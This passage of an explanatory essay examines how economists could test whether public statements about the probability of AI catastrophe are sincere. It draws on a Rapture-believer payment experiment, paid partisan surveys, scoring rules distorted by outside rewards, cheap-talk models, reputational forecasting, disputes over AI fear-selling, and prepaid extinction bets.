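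Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, after the three researchers who published it in 1964. She does best by answering honestly, because her cutoff determines which offers she accepts but not how much they pay. Suppose she would wait for $10 but circles only amounts of $100 or more to seem devout. If the ball shows $50, she gets $5 today instead of the later $50 she would have preferred.

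The researchers also varied how much a false answer would cost. For a randomly chosen half of each group, the choices counted if a single coin came up heads. For the other half, they counted only if four coins all came up heads, which has a chance of about 6%. When the choices counted, a person who circled every amount from $5 upwards could expect $79 on average, so someone who privately expected the world to go on but refused all the later amounts would give up about $74. Taking the coin tosses into account, she would lose about $37 on average with one coin and less than $5 with four, ignoring the wait for the money.

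The researchers made this comparison because they suspected that people partly choose their religious beliefs. In their model, a person who thinks only full believers will be saved has a reason to believe fully, even if it leads her to save too little money for a future that may arrive after all. If the belief becomes more expensive to hold, people who were barely persuaded should give it up.

Participants answered in private, and the researchers promised not to publish individual answers or collect identifying details. They paid people at a separate station, using the same procedure whatever they had chosen. Otherwise, a follower who turned down $500 in front of her friends might have done so to win their approval. The researchers did see the answer sheets, though, and asked anyone who had circled nothing to confirm that she wanted more than $500, so she could still have been trying to impress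 them.

### How a cutoff becomes a probability

Of the 23 Camping followers, 22 would not give up $5 today for any later payment on the sheet, and the other wanted $200. With each refusal counted as $500, the followers' median cutoff was $500 and their mean was $487. The 29 Adventists had a median cutoff of $7 and a mean of about $20.

To turn these figures into a belief, let *d* be the value today of a dollar that is certain to arrive in four weeks. Let *s* be the probability a person gives to the world carrying on as usual, and *V* her cutoff. She is indifferent between $5 today and *V* dollars later when

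5 = *d* × *s* × *V*.

The Adventists attached no importance to 21 May, so we can set *s* at 1 for them. Their median cutoff of $7 gives 5 = 7*d*, so *d* is 5/7, or about 0.71. If the followers were equally impatient, their median cutoff gives

*s* = 5 / (0.714 × 500) = 7/500 = 1.4%.

The followers' median cutoff therefore implies a 98.6% belief in the Rapture, and their mean cutoff implies 98.56%. These figures are minimums, because a follower who refused $500 might also have refused $5,000.

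The calculation attributes the whole difference between the groups to belief, but people might also refuse a later payment because they are impatient or doubt that the cheque will be good. For either reason to explain the result, a follower with no belief in the Rapture would have to value $500 in a month at less than $5, or think there was less than about a 1.4% chance that the researchers would pay. The Adventists heard the same promise from the same researchers, and they were mostly content to wait for a few extra dollars. It is much more likely that the followers meant what they said. In the questionnaire, which paid nothing for accuracy, most had also said they were certain about the date.

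The sample, however, was small and not random. The researchers surveyed 27 people at the Bible study but excluded a mother and daughter who had discussed the choice and two people who turned out not to be followers. Across both groups, about half of those who came forward declined to continue after reading the consent form. Some said the exercise resembled gambling or work on the Sabbath. Augenblick and colleagues infer that the strictest believers stayed away, which would mean the result understates how strongly followers believed. But followers with private doubts might also have declined, to avoid putting those doubts on paper.

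The $500 ceiling makes it hard to tell how strong the belief was. At the Adventists' rate of impatience, a person 99% sure of the Rapture would want $700 to wait, and a person 99.9999% sure would want $7 million. Both would give the same answer on this sheet. Research ethics rules kept the economists from offering sums large enough to seem coercive.

The ceiling also weakens the comparison between the two payment chances. Augenblick and colleagues found no significant difference between the 6% and 50% groups, and the journal version, *The economics of faith* (2016), describes the beliefs as unresponsive to price. But a difference could hardly have appeared when all but one follower was at the top of the scale. An average loss of $37 wasn't enough to make these followers abandon the prophecy, but that is a small sum compared with salvation or self-respect.

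When 21 May passed, followers on an online forum began proposing new dates. Within two hours of the predicted start, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay suggesting that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When that passed too, someone pointed out that the essay had overlooked daylight saving time. This is what one would expect from people who had believed the prophecy and wanted to rescue it, but it is weaker evidence than the cheques because posting was free and other members were reading.

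### Why a 10% belief would be invisible

Camping's followers were nearly certain that a catastrophe would happen on a particular day. Most people who warn about AI are not certain and don't name a day, and the method quickly becomes less able to detect a belief as the belief gets weaker. The table uses the same formula and the Adventists' median rate of impatience.

| Belief that money will be worthless in four weeks | Cutoff |
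|---|---|
| 0% | $7.00 |
| 1% | $7.07 |
| 10% | $7.78 |
| 50% | $14.00 |
| 90% | $70.00 |
| 98.6% | $500.00 |

A person who gave the Rapture a 10% chance would have asked for 78 cents more than a person who gave it none. The Adventists' answers varied by far more than 78 cents, with a mean almost three times the median. Someone who wanted $14 because he was short of cash would give the same answer as a patient person who thought the world had a 50% chance of ending.

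A larger sample could reveal an average difference between two groups. If people's cutoffs typically differ by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to doom, researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a belief in a 10% chance of doom. They still couldn't tell whether any particular person held that belief.

The four-week wait makes this worse. A speaker who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next ten years, with the same danger every month, would put the chance in the next four weeks at about 0.08%. Her cutoff would rise from $7 by about half a cent. A ten-year wait would cover the full 10% risk, but her cutoff would then also reflect ten years of impatience, which is a problem for prepaid bets too.

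An experimenter could control for a person's impatience by asking how much money she would want for waiting until just before the feared date, and how much for waiting until just after it, since the two waits are nearly equal in length. A follower of Camping should want much more to wait until 22 May than until 20 May. Few people who worry about AI have named a day that would allow this comparison.

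Several of Camping's followers told the researchers that they were spending their savings or making similar decisions. If a speaker who is worried about AI does nothing like this, we can conclude that he isn't nearly certain of imminent doom, but he probably never claimed to be.

### Paying Democrats and Republicans for correct answers

Politics may be a closer model for opinions about AI than religious prophecy. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that some people state a high p(doom) to show they belong to a group, and if so, others could state a low one for the same reason. Political scientists have studied this possibility in surveys about the economy. They call an answer *expressive* if a person gives it to support her side and it is more partisan than what she actually thinks.

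Partisans answer the same factual questions differently. Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 survey, more than 80% of strong Republicans said that unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Either many Democrats were mistaken or some did not want to give Reagan the credit.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested how much of such a gap is expressive by paying some people for correct answers. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) describes the first experiment. Everyone answered the same factual questions, but a randomly chosen group also entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and each correct answer improved their chances. On questions where unpaid Democrats and Republicans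 disagreed, the incentive reduced the gap by about 55% on average. In a second experiment, payment reduced it by about 60%. Caplan, who had long argued that people indulge in political irrationality because it has so little effect on their own lives, wrote at Econlib (2013) that effects of this size surprised even him.

Bullock and colleagues explain the results with a model in which people weigh the pleasure of cheering for their party against the money they expect to lose by it. Suppose a correct answer pays $1. A Democrat who is 90% sure that unemployment fell, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it rose, loses 85 cents on average by saying that it rose. She will say so only if the pleasure of cheering is worth more than 85 cents to her. But if she has no idea, and thinks every answer equally likely, she loses nothing by choosing the one that favors her party, so payment for accuracy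 can't discourage her from cheering.

The researchers therefore also paid some people in the second experiment for admitting that they did not know. If she has no idea which of four answers is right, any guess is worth 25 cents on average. When "don't know" pays a certain 33 cents, cheering costs her 8 cents. The gap was about 80% smaller among people offered payments of this kind than among unpaid people. In Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters' Perception of the Facts*, Bullock says that even slight encouragement to admit ignorance makes the gap collapse. Much of the apparent disagreement may come from people who have hardly any belief on the subject. If the model is right, someone with only a vague view of AI risk can also side with her camp at little expected cost, even if a sponsor pays for accuracy.

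In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) ran a similar test on nationally representative samples of 618 Americans in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Participants answered five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate and the national debt, under a time limit that made it hard to look anything up. In 2004, some participants earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, a third earned $2 for each correct answer, and another third were unpaid but read a message saying that it was really important to answer as accurately as they could.

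The researchers measured bias as the share of answers that were wrong in favour of the person's own party minus the share that were wrong in favour of the other party. Over both surveys, unpaid partisans erred in their own party's favour 39.6% of the time and in the other's 28.1% of the time, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment reduced the bias by a little under half, to 6.1 points. In the 2008 survey, bias was 9.9 points without any incentive, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the unpaid appeal.

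These figures leave out people whose questions mentioned President Bush by name. Among those people, payment and the appeal had only about half as much effect, though a difference of that size could have arisen by chance. If the difference is real, the wording of questions about AI matters too, and "What is your p(doom)?" is a highly partisan wording.

### Did the money uncover a belief or create one?

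The payments in the first of these studies may have changed what respondents believed, rather than exposing insincere answers. Marginal Revolution took the study as evidence that respondents "don't actually believe what they say", but most people don't know the unemployment rate and, when surveyed, work out an answer on the spot. A Democrat under a Republican president may reason that the economy must be doing badly because Republicans are running it. Offered a dollar, she thinks a little longer and remembers that two of her neighbours have recently found jobs. Both answers are sincere, but the money has changed what she believes. Political scientists, including Bullock and Lenz (2019) in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, call her reasoning before she was offered money *congenial inference*.

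Some of Prior and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. A polite request worked as well as $2 an answer, although it gave people who were deliberately cheering no financial reason to stop. The median time on screen was 9 seconds without an incentive, 22 with the request and 30 with payment, though people in the last two groups also had more instructions to read. The request barely changed the share of correct answers, from 33.2% to 33.5%, and this may be the most telling result. Errors favouring a person's own party became less common, but errors favouring the other party became more common. If people had been hiding the right answer, the request should have led more of them to give it. They seem instead to have tried to correct for their own bias without knowing the right answer.

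Other results from the same study are easier to explain as concealment. The incentives made no difference to people who knew little about politics, but they removed the extra bias of those who knew a lot. This fits concealment because people can hide an awkward fact only if they know it. But knowledgeable people also have more to draw on when they stop to think, so the incentives may instead have reduced their bias by making them think harder.

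The political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks found a clearer case after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. They showed people photographs of the crowds at his and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which picture had more people in it. About 15% of Republicans chose Trump's, which had fewer, compared with 4% of Democrats. The answer was plainly visible in the photographs, so at least some of the Republicans were probably showing support for Trump rather than saying what they believed. But Adam Berinsky reported in 2018 that few people were insincere when they endorsed political rumours, such as the claim that Obama is a Muslim.

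Later reviews have made the early estimates look high. Malka and Adelman conclude in *Expressive Survey Responding* that the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political matters is "limited and ambiguous". PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* describes Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies from 25 articles. On average, payments, requests for honesty and other treatments reduced the difference between the parties from about 19% of the answer scale to about 14%. Because this average covers more than payment, it doesn't contradict the 55% and 60% that Bullock and colleagues found on their own questions, but it does suggest that answers to those questions were unusually easy to shift. Both explanations predict a larger effect among strong partisans and educated people, but Graham did not find one.

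If payment and similar treatments remove only a quarter of the gap, some of the remaining three quarters may still be insincere. A person who enjoys cheering more than she would enjoy an extra dollar will go on cheering, and her answer will look just like a firm belief.

### Anonymous believers and public figures

Whether payment makes people think harder matters less when the person is a prominent speaker on AI. Someone who has written a book about extinction, or spent years rebutting such books, has presumably already thought about the answer. If such a speaker gave one probability in public and a very different one for pay in private, it would be hard to attribute the difference to a moment's extra thought.

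This method is hard to apply to a single speaker. Prior and colleagues randomly assigned hundreds of people to be paid or not, so they could show that payment changed partisans' answers on average. They couldn't tell which people had been answering to support their party rather than to report what they believed. A single speaker has no control group, and if a sponsor asks him the same question with and without payment, he will remember his first answer and may want to be consistent. Researchers could pay a large group of speakers to answer anonymously and compare the average with what the same people say in public. This might show that worriers or sceptics as a group adjust their figures in public, but not whether any particular speaker does. The questions would also have to be resolved soon enough for researchers to pay for correct answers.

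Publishing the answers would identify the speakers but remove the privacy these experiments relied on. Camping's followers did not have to defend their answers to the rest of their Bible study, and partisans did not have to explain to their party why they had said unemployment fell. They had little to sell and almost no audience, so a payment of a few dollars, or at most a few hundred, could be their largest material incentive. A well-known author or executive is accountable to readers, donors, employees or shareholders, who would also see his paid answer.

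## Rewards outside the payment: sales, funding, reputation and policy

If a scoring rule is used to score a speaker's forecasts about AI, but her book sales, grants or share price also depend on what she says, we can calculate how far those outside rewards will move the probability she reports from the one she believes.

Let *v* be the outside reward, in dollars, for each unit of stated probability. A speaker would gain *v* by going from 0% to 100%, and a hundredth of *v* for each percentage point. If a sponsor scores her under the quadratic rule with scale *b*, reporting *r* when she believes *p* costs her *b*(*r* − *p*)² on average. The part of her expected income that depends on her report is therefore

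*vr* − *b*(*r* − *p*)².

Raising her report slightly earns her *v* per unit from outside and costs her 2*b*(*r* − *p*) per unit under the rule. She does best where the two are equal, which is at

*r* = *p* + *v*/(2*b*).

If this comes to more than 1 she reports 100%, and if it comes to less than 0 she reports 0%.

Suppose an author believes there is a 5% chance that AI causes a named catastrophe by 2035, and each percentage point she adds to her public estimate earns her $1,000 more in sales and speaking fees, so her *v* is $100,000. An executive also believes 5%, but his customers and investors want reassurance, so each point he adds costs him $1,000 and his *v* is −$100,000.

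| Scale of the scoring rule, *b* | Author's best report | Executive's best report |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| $100,000 | 55% | 0% |
| $1 million | 10% | 0% |
| $5 million | 6% | 4% |
| $50 million | 5.1% | 4.9% |

On the $1,000 scale, saying 25% instead of 5% costs the author $40 on average and earns her $20,000, so she has no reason to stop at 25%. To limit her exaggeration to one percentage point, the sponsor would need a $5 million scale. If she then says 6% and the catastrophe happens, the rule deducts about $4.4 million from her fee. The sponsor could offer a fee large enough to cover this deduction, but the average payout would then be about $4.2 million if the chance is 5%. Otherwise, she would have to risk her own money. Both sums are far larger than the most she could earn by lying, which is $95,000.

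Even the $50 million scale leaves a small distortion, because the expected loss from exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration. At $5 million, exaggerating by the first tenth of a percentage point earns the author $100 and costs her $5. The logarithmic rule also leaves some distortion, but it requires smaller payments at low probabilities. To hold the author to 6%, the payments with and without a catastrophe would have to differ by about $1.6 million, compared with $4.4 million under the quadratic rule. At the earlier $278 scale, she would report 99.7% under the logarithmic rule.

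Understating the risk is even harder to deter when the speaker's true belief is low, because a small understatement is enough to reach zero. The executive who believes the risk is 5% says it is zero at every scale up to $1 million. A sceptic who believes it is 0.5% and has the same outside reward says zero at every scale up to $10 million. Real outside rewards can also be much larger than $1,000 a point. If a man owns a company worth $3 billion, and each point he adds to his stated risk lowers its value by 0.1%, he loses $3 million a point. Keeping his stated risk within a point of his belief would take a scale of $15 billion.

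Some outside rewards depend on passing a threshold. Suppose a foundation gives $50,000 to anyone who puts the risk at 10% or more. A sponsor would need a scale of $20 million to stop a person who believes 5% from claiming the grant. Even at that scale, a person who believes 9% would still claim it, since overstating her belief by one percentage point costs her only $2,000.

If we know whether a speaker gains from reporting a higher or a lower probability, we can use the formula to put a limit on their credence. The author's report is never below her credence, so if she says 10%, she believes at most 10%. The executive's report is never above his, so if he says 4%, he believes at least 4%. If two authors gain at the same rate, the difference between their reports equals the difference between their credences, unless either report has reached 100%.

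### When the report decides a policy

Some speakers care more about policy than about income. An advocate who wants strict rules for AI, or an investor who wants none, gains if officials act on the forecast they give. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study this problem with the example of a city that asks experts how likely a severe flood is in the next five years and uses their average answer to decide how much to spend on flood barriers. One expert may have ties to a construction company and want the city to spend more, while another may own land that the barriers would make less valuable.

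In their model, each expert has a private belief about the flood and a private interest in the decision, measured by what she gains or loses from each dollar the city spends. The city announces how it will turn reports into spending and how it will pay the experts, using a proper scoring rule for each and a total budget of β. Wüthrich and colleagues then ask how far the city's spending will be from what it would have chosen if it had known the experts' true beliefs. They use γ for a limit on the experts' combined interests, counting gains and losses alike.

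They prove that no finite budget can rule out manipulation unless the city ignores the experts. However small γ is, there are beliefs and interests for which the city spends the wrong amount in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no expert could do better by changing hers. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, and for small γ, the error is at least

(γ/β) × sensitivity,

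where the sensitivity measures how strongly the intended decision responds to the experts' beliefs. If the city spends ℓ dollars times the average probability, and consults *n* experts, the sensitivity is about ℓ²/*n*. The square appears because a more responsive city gives each expert more reason to lie and also turns each lie into a larger mistake.

Suppose the city will spend $30 million plus $1 million for each percentage point in the experts' average forecast, and has $5 million to pay 20 experts. Under the payment rule that Wüthrich and colleagues propose, an expert who says 90% receives about $124,600 if there is a severe flood and $49,600 if there isn't. Now suppose each expert also gains a quarter of a cent from every dollar the city spends. By the formula *v*/(2*b*), each expert does best to overstate the risk by 15 points, so the city spends $15 million too much. If it had $100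 million to pay the experts, it would overspend by $750,000.

Because of the division by *n*, asking more experts helps the city, but only if γ, which is a total for the whole panel, stays fixed. If each new expert gains as much from spending as the others do, γ grows in proportion to *n* and the advantage of a larger panel disappears. This second case seems closer to the debate about AI policy, where a hundred advocates of the same law may each want it as much as a single advocate would.

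A policymaker can get more from a budget for paying experts by spending it where lies do the most damage. Suppose an official will do nothing about a risk below 5%, require full licensing above 15%, and phase in the rules between the two. An expert who believes the risk is 8% but reports 12% would change the policy a good deal, whereas exaggerating from 40% to 50% would have no effect. Wüthrich and colleagues propose an *adaptive-payment mechanism*, which makes the payment more sensitive to the expert's report where the decision is too. With one expert in this example, a small lie would cost the expert 11 times as much between 5% and 15% as it would elsewhere. They prove that no other mechanism can do much better for a broad family of decisions with this structure.

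Abrupt decisions are worse. If the official required full licensing at 10% or more and nothing below that, an expert whose estimate was near 10% could change the whole policy with a tiny lie. Wüthrich and colleagues show that any such jump leaves room for an error of at least a sixteenth of the jump's size, no matter what the budget is or how small the experts' interests are. Laws and treaties often have such thresholds.

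The result is more hopeful when the experts' interest in the outcome comes from a bribe. Suppose a construction company earns 5% profit on whatever the city spends and offers the experts a share of the spending. It would have to pay that share on all the spending, including the $30 million the city would have spent anyway, but the bribe raises its profit only through the increase. If the city pays the experts enough for accuracy, no bribe is worth its cost to the company, and the experts tell the truth. A budget of $100 million for these payments is enough with one expert, $5 million with 20, and $1 million with 100.

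The result depends on the form of the bribe. A company that knew an expert's honest answer could offer her a fixed sum to add one point to it. With 20 experts and a $5 million budget, the extra point would cost her about $4 in expected payment. It would raise the city's spending by $50,000 and the company's profit by $2,500, so she and the company could easily agree on a price. But few of the rewards for talking about AI are bribes. Readers buy an alarming book without working out whether the author's exaggeration is worth the money, and an investor who reassures people gains through his shares without anyone making him an offer.

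### Deducting the outside reward

If the sponsor knew what a speaker gained outside the payment, he could subtract it. He could pay the author by the quadratic rule, minus $1,000 for every percentage point she states. The deduction would cancel her income from extra sales, and she would do best to say 5%, even on the $1,000 scale. For the executive, the sponsor would add $1,000 for every point.

The computer scientist Craig Boutilier calls such payments *compensation rules*. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), he describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. Her weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proves that honesty is the forecaster's best policy if and only if his payment equals a proper score minus whatever he gains from the decision his forecast leads to. The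 mayor doesn't have to tell him in advance how likely rain must be for her to choose the hall, as long as she promises to deduct his gain afterwards.

But she has to know what renting the hall is worth to him. If our sponsor thinks the author gains $1,000 a point when she gains $1,500, the author still gains $500 a point by exaggerating, and on the $1,000 scale she will say 100%. Boutilier shows that if the sponsor can place what each decision is worth to the speaker within a range of width δ, the speaker can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. Under the quadratic rule, *b*(*r* − *p*)² therefore cannot exceed 2δ. With a range of $10,000 and a scale of $1 million, the speaker's report could still be 14 points from her credence.

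Even a speaker may have little idea what a warning will bring her. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the attention that similar warnings received. Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had roughly 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centres by September. A sponsor who based his deduction for Coxon on Sharma's audience would have underestimated Coxon's audience by a factor of about 100. He would also have had to allow for what the speakers gave up by resigning.

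A speaker can also refuse to take part. If the author turns the sponsor down, she can still say 100% in interviews and collect her $100,000. To be sure she accepts, the sponsor has to offer at least as much as she could hope to get without him. Boutilier advises consulting experts who have little stake in the decision or share the decision maker's interests, or experts the decision maker can require to answer. This is sensible for a city that needs a forecast, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular author or executive is sincere.

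### What a listener can learn from a biased adviser

Most public claims about AI danger carry no scored payment, so *b* is zero. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when he knows the adviser's interests differ from his own.

Suppose an official is setting the strictness of AI rules on a scale from 0 to 1. He wants it to match the danger, which he thinks is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. A safety researcher knows the danger exactly, but wants rules that are stricter by an amount *d*. If the official believed whatever number she gave, she would add *d* to the truth. Since he knows this, he would subtract *d*, which would give her a reason to add more. Exact numbers therefore cannot be credible. Crawford and Sobel show that an adviser like her in effect tells the official only which of several ranges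 the truth lies in.

*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows that each range in this example must be wider than the one below it by 4*d*. If *d* is 0.1, there is room for only two ranges, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. The official hears either "low" or "high" and sets the strictness at the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A researcher who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 would like a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to prefer either message. If *d* is 0.01, she can distinguish seven ranges, and if it is 0.25 or more, she can say nothing useful.

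The ranges are narrower at the bottom of the scale, so an official learns more when a researcher known to favour strict rules says the danger is low than when she says it is high. If an adviser favours loose rules, the official learns more from a warning that the danger is high.

The author who earns $1,000 a point gains from a higher number whatever she believes. This researcher wants rules only a little stricter than the official does, so when the danger is small she doesn't want him to think it is enormous. Wolitzky notes that a listener learns nothing from an adviser who always wants the same one of two actions. But he also describes a seller with two products who wants only to make a sale, and who can still credibly say which is better. In that example, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. An advocate who gains equally from alarm about engineered pandemics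 and about AI escaping human control could also credibly tell us which she fears more, though not how much she fears either. If she had even a slight private reason to promote one of the two, her answer might reflect that reason instead.

Adding a small stake to cheap talk changes little. Kartik's (2003) *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* extends Crawford and Sobel's model by penalizing the adviser for some misreporting, and finds that as the penalty shrinks, the result comes arbitrarily close to that of pure cheap talk. A $1,000 bet is a small stake in this sense for someone who earns $100,000 from the claim, and the publicity from the bet may be worth more than the stake.

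### Wanting to look well informed

The speakers discussed so far gain from alarm or from calm. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show that full honesty is usually impossible even when a speaker wants only a reputation for being well informed, although people earn that reputation by being right.

In their simplest example, an expert has a private clue that points either towards an event or away from it, and she tells the audience which. The audience later sees what happened and thinks better of her if she was right. Suppose clues of this kind are right 70% of the time, and everyone starts out thinking that a catastrophe has a 5% chance. If her clue points to a catastrophe, Bayes' rule gives her a new probability of

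(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 11%.

She is now twice as worried as the public. But she still thinks there is an 89% chance that "no catastrophe" will turn out to be right, so she says that. She would say it whatever her clue, so an audience that understands this learns nothing from her. With clues that are right 70% of the time, she can be honest only if the starting probability is between 30% and 70%. For an event with a starting probability of 5%, her clues would have to be right at least 95% of the time. Experts who care about their reputations may therefore stay silent about unlikely catastrophes even when they have found a reason to worry.

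An expert who can give a number instead of a yes or no still has a reason to misreport, as Ottaviani and Sørensen show in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, also from 2006. Suppose the public expects human-level AI in 2040, her own research points to 2030, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 2035. If she gives it, an audience that trusts her will infer that her research pointed to 2030 and judge the research by how close 2030 turns out to be. She thinks the true date is more likely to be near 2035, so she says 2037 or 2038 to make the audience think her research pointed to 2035.

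An audience that expects this won't take her forecast at face value. In equilibrium, she can't systematically mislead the audience, but she also can't tell it everything she knows. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), an earlier version of the theory, concludes that such an expert can credibly convey the direction of her information but not its strength. For example, she could persuade people that human-level AI will come sooner than they think, but she couldn't credibly tell them how much sooner.

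Concern for reputation can also push forecasts away from the consensus. Able experts have better private evidence and rely on it more, so they tend to hold more extreme views. If an expert knows how able she is, and the audience expects her to state her overall opinion, she may exaggerate to look more able. Contests with a single prize can have the same effect, as in the earlier example of 200 contestants. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of professional forecasters in which unusually high forecasts tended to be too high and unusually low ones too low, as we would expect if forecasters were exaggerating.

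The theory has some experimental support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani gave participants in a laboratory a reason to seem well informed and found that they were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. Participants also behaved in ways that the standard theory doesn't predict.

All these models assume that the audience will eventually learn the outcome. If AI causes extinction, no one will survive to credit those who predicted it, so a speaker who hopes to be proved right has reason to predict survival. But most audiences judge speakers before the outcome is known, partly by how well their views on AI match what the audience already thinks. Two people who both believe the chance of extinction is 5% could therefore report different numbers. One could go higher because her colleagues are safety researchers who mostly say 10%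 or more, and the other could go lower because his are academics who regard such figures as science fiction.

### Do audiences reward accuracy?

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts on politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that experts with a higher media profile were more overconfident than less famous ones. He suggested that the media favor people who explain everything with one big idea and express few doubts, and that these people forecast relatively badly.

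The famous experts in Tetlock's study more likely believed their forecasts than lied, because he kept his forecasters anonymous and they had little to gain from exaggerating to him. Attention probably either went to people who were already overconfident or made them so. His result also gives us no reason to favour one side on AI, since the media chose to quote both the prominent worriers and the prominent sceptics.

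A claim's reach is also weak evidence of its merits. Lichtenberg cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 100 million views don't make him more credible than Sharma.

### Charges of selling fear and reassurance

Someone who accuses a speaker of selling fear is claiming that *v* is positive and large enough to explain what the speaker says. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to obtain regulation that would favour it and damage start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's customers. He added that the California safety law the company had supported exempted firms with annual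 revenue below $500 million. He answers the claim about start-ups fairly, but he doesn't address Seymour's suggestion that frightening claims make the product look powerful, which would be true even if Anthropic opposed all regulation.

Sacks faced a similar charge himself. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that he had kept investments in hundreds of technology companies, many with links to AI, while helping make policy that could benefit them. Sacks, who had dismissed predictions of doom, called the article a "nothing burger" and denied any conflict of interest.

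Campaign groups have faced questions about their donors. In 2025 OpenAI sent a subpoena to Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI safety laws and had opposed OpenAI's restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had supported Elon Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that Musk was not behind the group. If he is right, Musk's funding was not a motive for Encode's campaigning, though any campaign group needs donors who share its concerns.

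Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In the book's online supplement, they wrote that they did not expect to make money from it and that the royalties would go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit organisation that employs them. A successful book could still bring the institute donations and influence, which they presumably want because they think the danger is real.

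These exchanges are mostly about the size and sign of *v*. An AI company can gain from either alarm or reassurance, so we may not even know the sign, and then we can't say whether an executive's stated 10% is higher or lower than what he believes. The sign is easier to guess for an author whose book predicts disaster, or for an investor who would lose money if the public became alarmed.

Having a motive to lie also doesn't prove that a person lied. The formula at the start of this section describes someone who cares only about money, but many people dislike lying and would pass up $1,000 a point to avoid it. They would report honestly with or without a scoring rule. An observer who doesn't know how much a speaker dislikes lying can't tell whether she believes her number or said it for the money.

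### Speakers who come to believe what pays

Suppose our author believed 5% when she began writing about AI. Ten years later she believes 25%, partly because readers and editors rewarded her only for noticing alarming evidence. On the $5 million scale she would report 26%, which is within a point of her credence, and she would be sincere in the ordinary sense. But those rewards would have influenced her belief, and paying her for accuracy now would not undo that. An executive who has spent ten years reassuring investors might sincerely believe 0.5% for a similar reason.

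There is good evidence that people persuade themselves in this way. "Self-Persuasion" (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports on international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters' beliefs about factual questions shifted towards the side they had to argue, even though the researchers paid them for accurate answers. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the researchers paid ten times as much. A speaker who has built a career on a position has much more reason to persuade herself than these debaters, who had no lasting stake in their side.

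We can sometimes check whether the belief came before the reward. Amodei was concerned about superintelligence before Anthropic existed, so the company's commercial interests can't have created that concern. They could still have influenced later changes in his estimate of the risk, or made it harder for him to abandon his view that a careful company should build the technology. Similarly, if a sceptic doubted the danger before he founded an AI company, his shares didn't cause his doubts, but they may make those doubts harder to give up.

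Rewards can also distort what the public hears without changing anyone's mind, by favoring speakers who already hold certain views. Even a perfect test of sincerity could miss this distortion, because every speaker could be sincere. For example, a thousand researchers might have sincere estimates of the risk from AI that are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, with an average of 10%. If publishers and broadcasters want only those above 15%, the public will hear an average of 17.5%. If companies hire and promote only speakers below 5%, their customers will hear an average of 2.5%.

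## Bets on human extinction that are paid in advance

Even a sponsor who knew exactly what a speaker gained from alarm or calm would have to pay her after the outcome, and extinction would leave nobody to pay. Under the quadratic rule, with the fee and the scale both set at *b*, a speaker who reports *r* receives *b*(1 − *r*²) if people survive and nothing of use if they don't. With a credence of *p*, she therefore values the scheme at

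(1 − *p*) · *b*(1 − *r*²),

which is highest at *r* = 0 whatever she believes. On a $1,000 scale, someone who gives extinction a 90% chance expects $100 if she says zero and $19 if she says 90%. A larger scale would not help.

An ordinary bet fails for the same reason. A pessimist who agrees to pay $100 if the world survives and receive $1,000 if it ends can lose the $100 but can never spend the $1,000. She should refuse the bet even if she is nearly certain that the world will end.

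### Paying the pessimist first

A prepaid bet avoids this problem. The economist Garett Jones (Econlib, 2012) called this an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist pays only if things turn out fine. In his example, someone who expects a catastrophe within 12 years takes $1 today and, if the catastrophe doesn't happen, repays perhaps $2, or $4 if she can't offer collateral.

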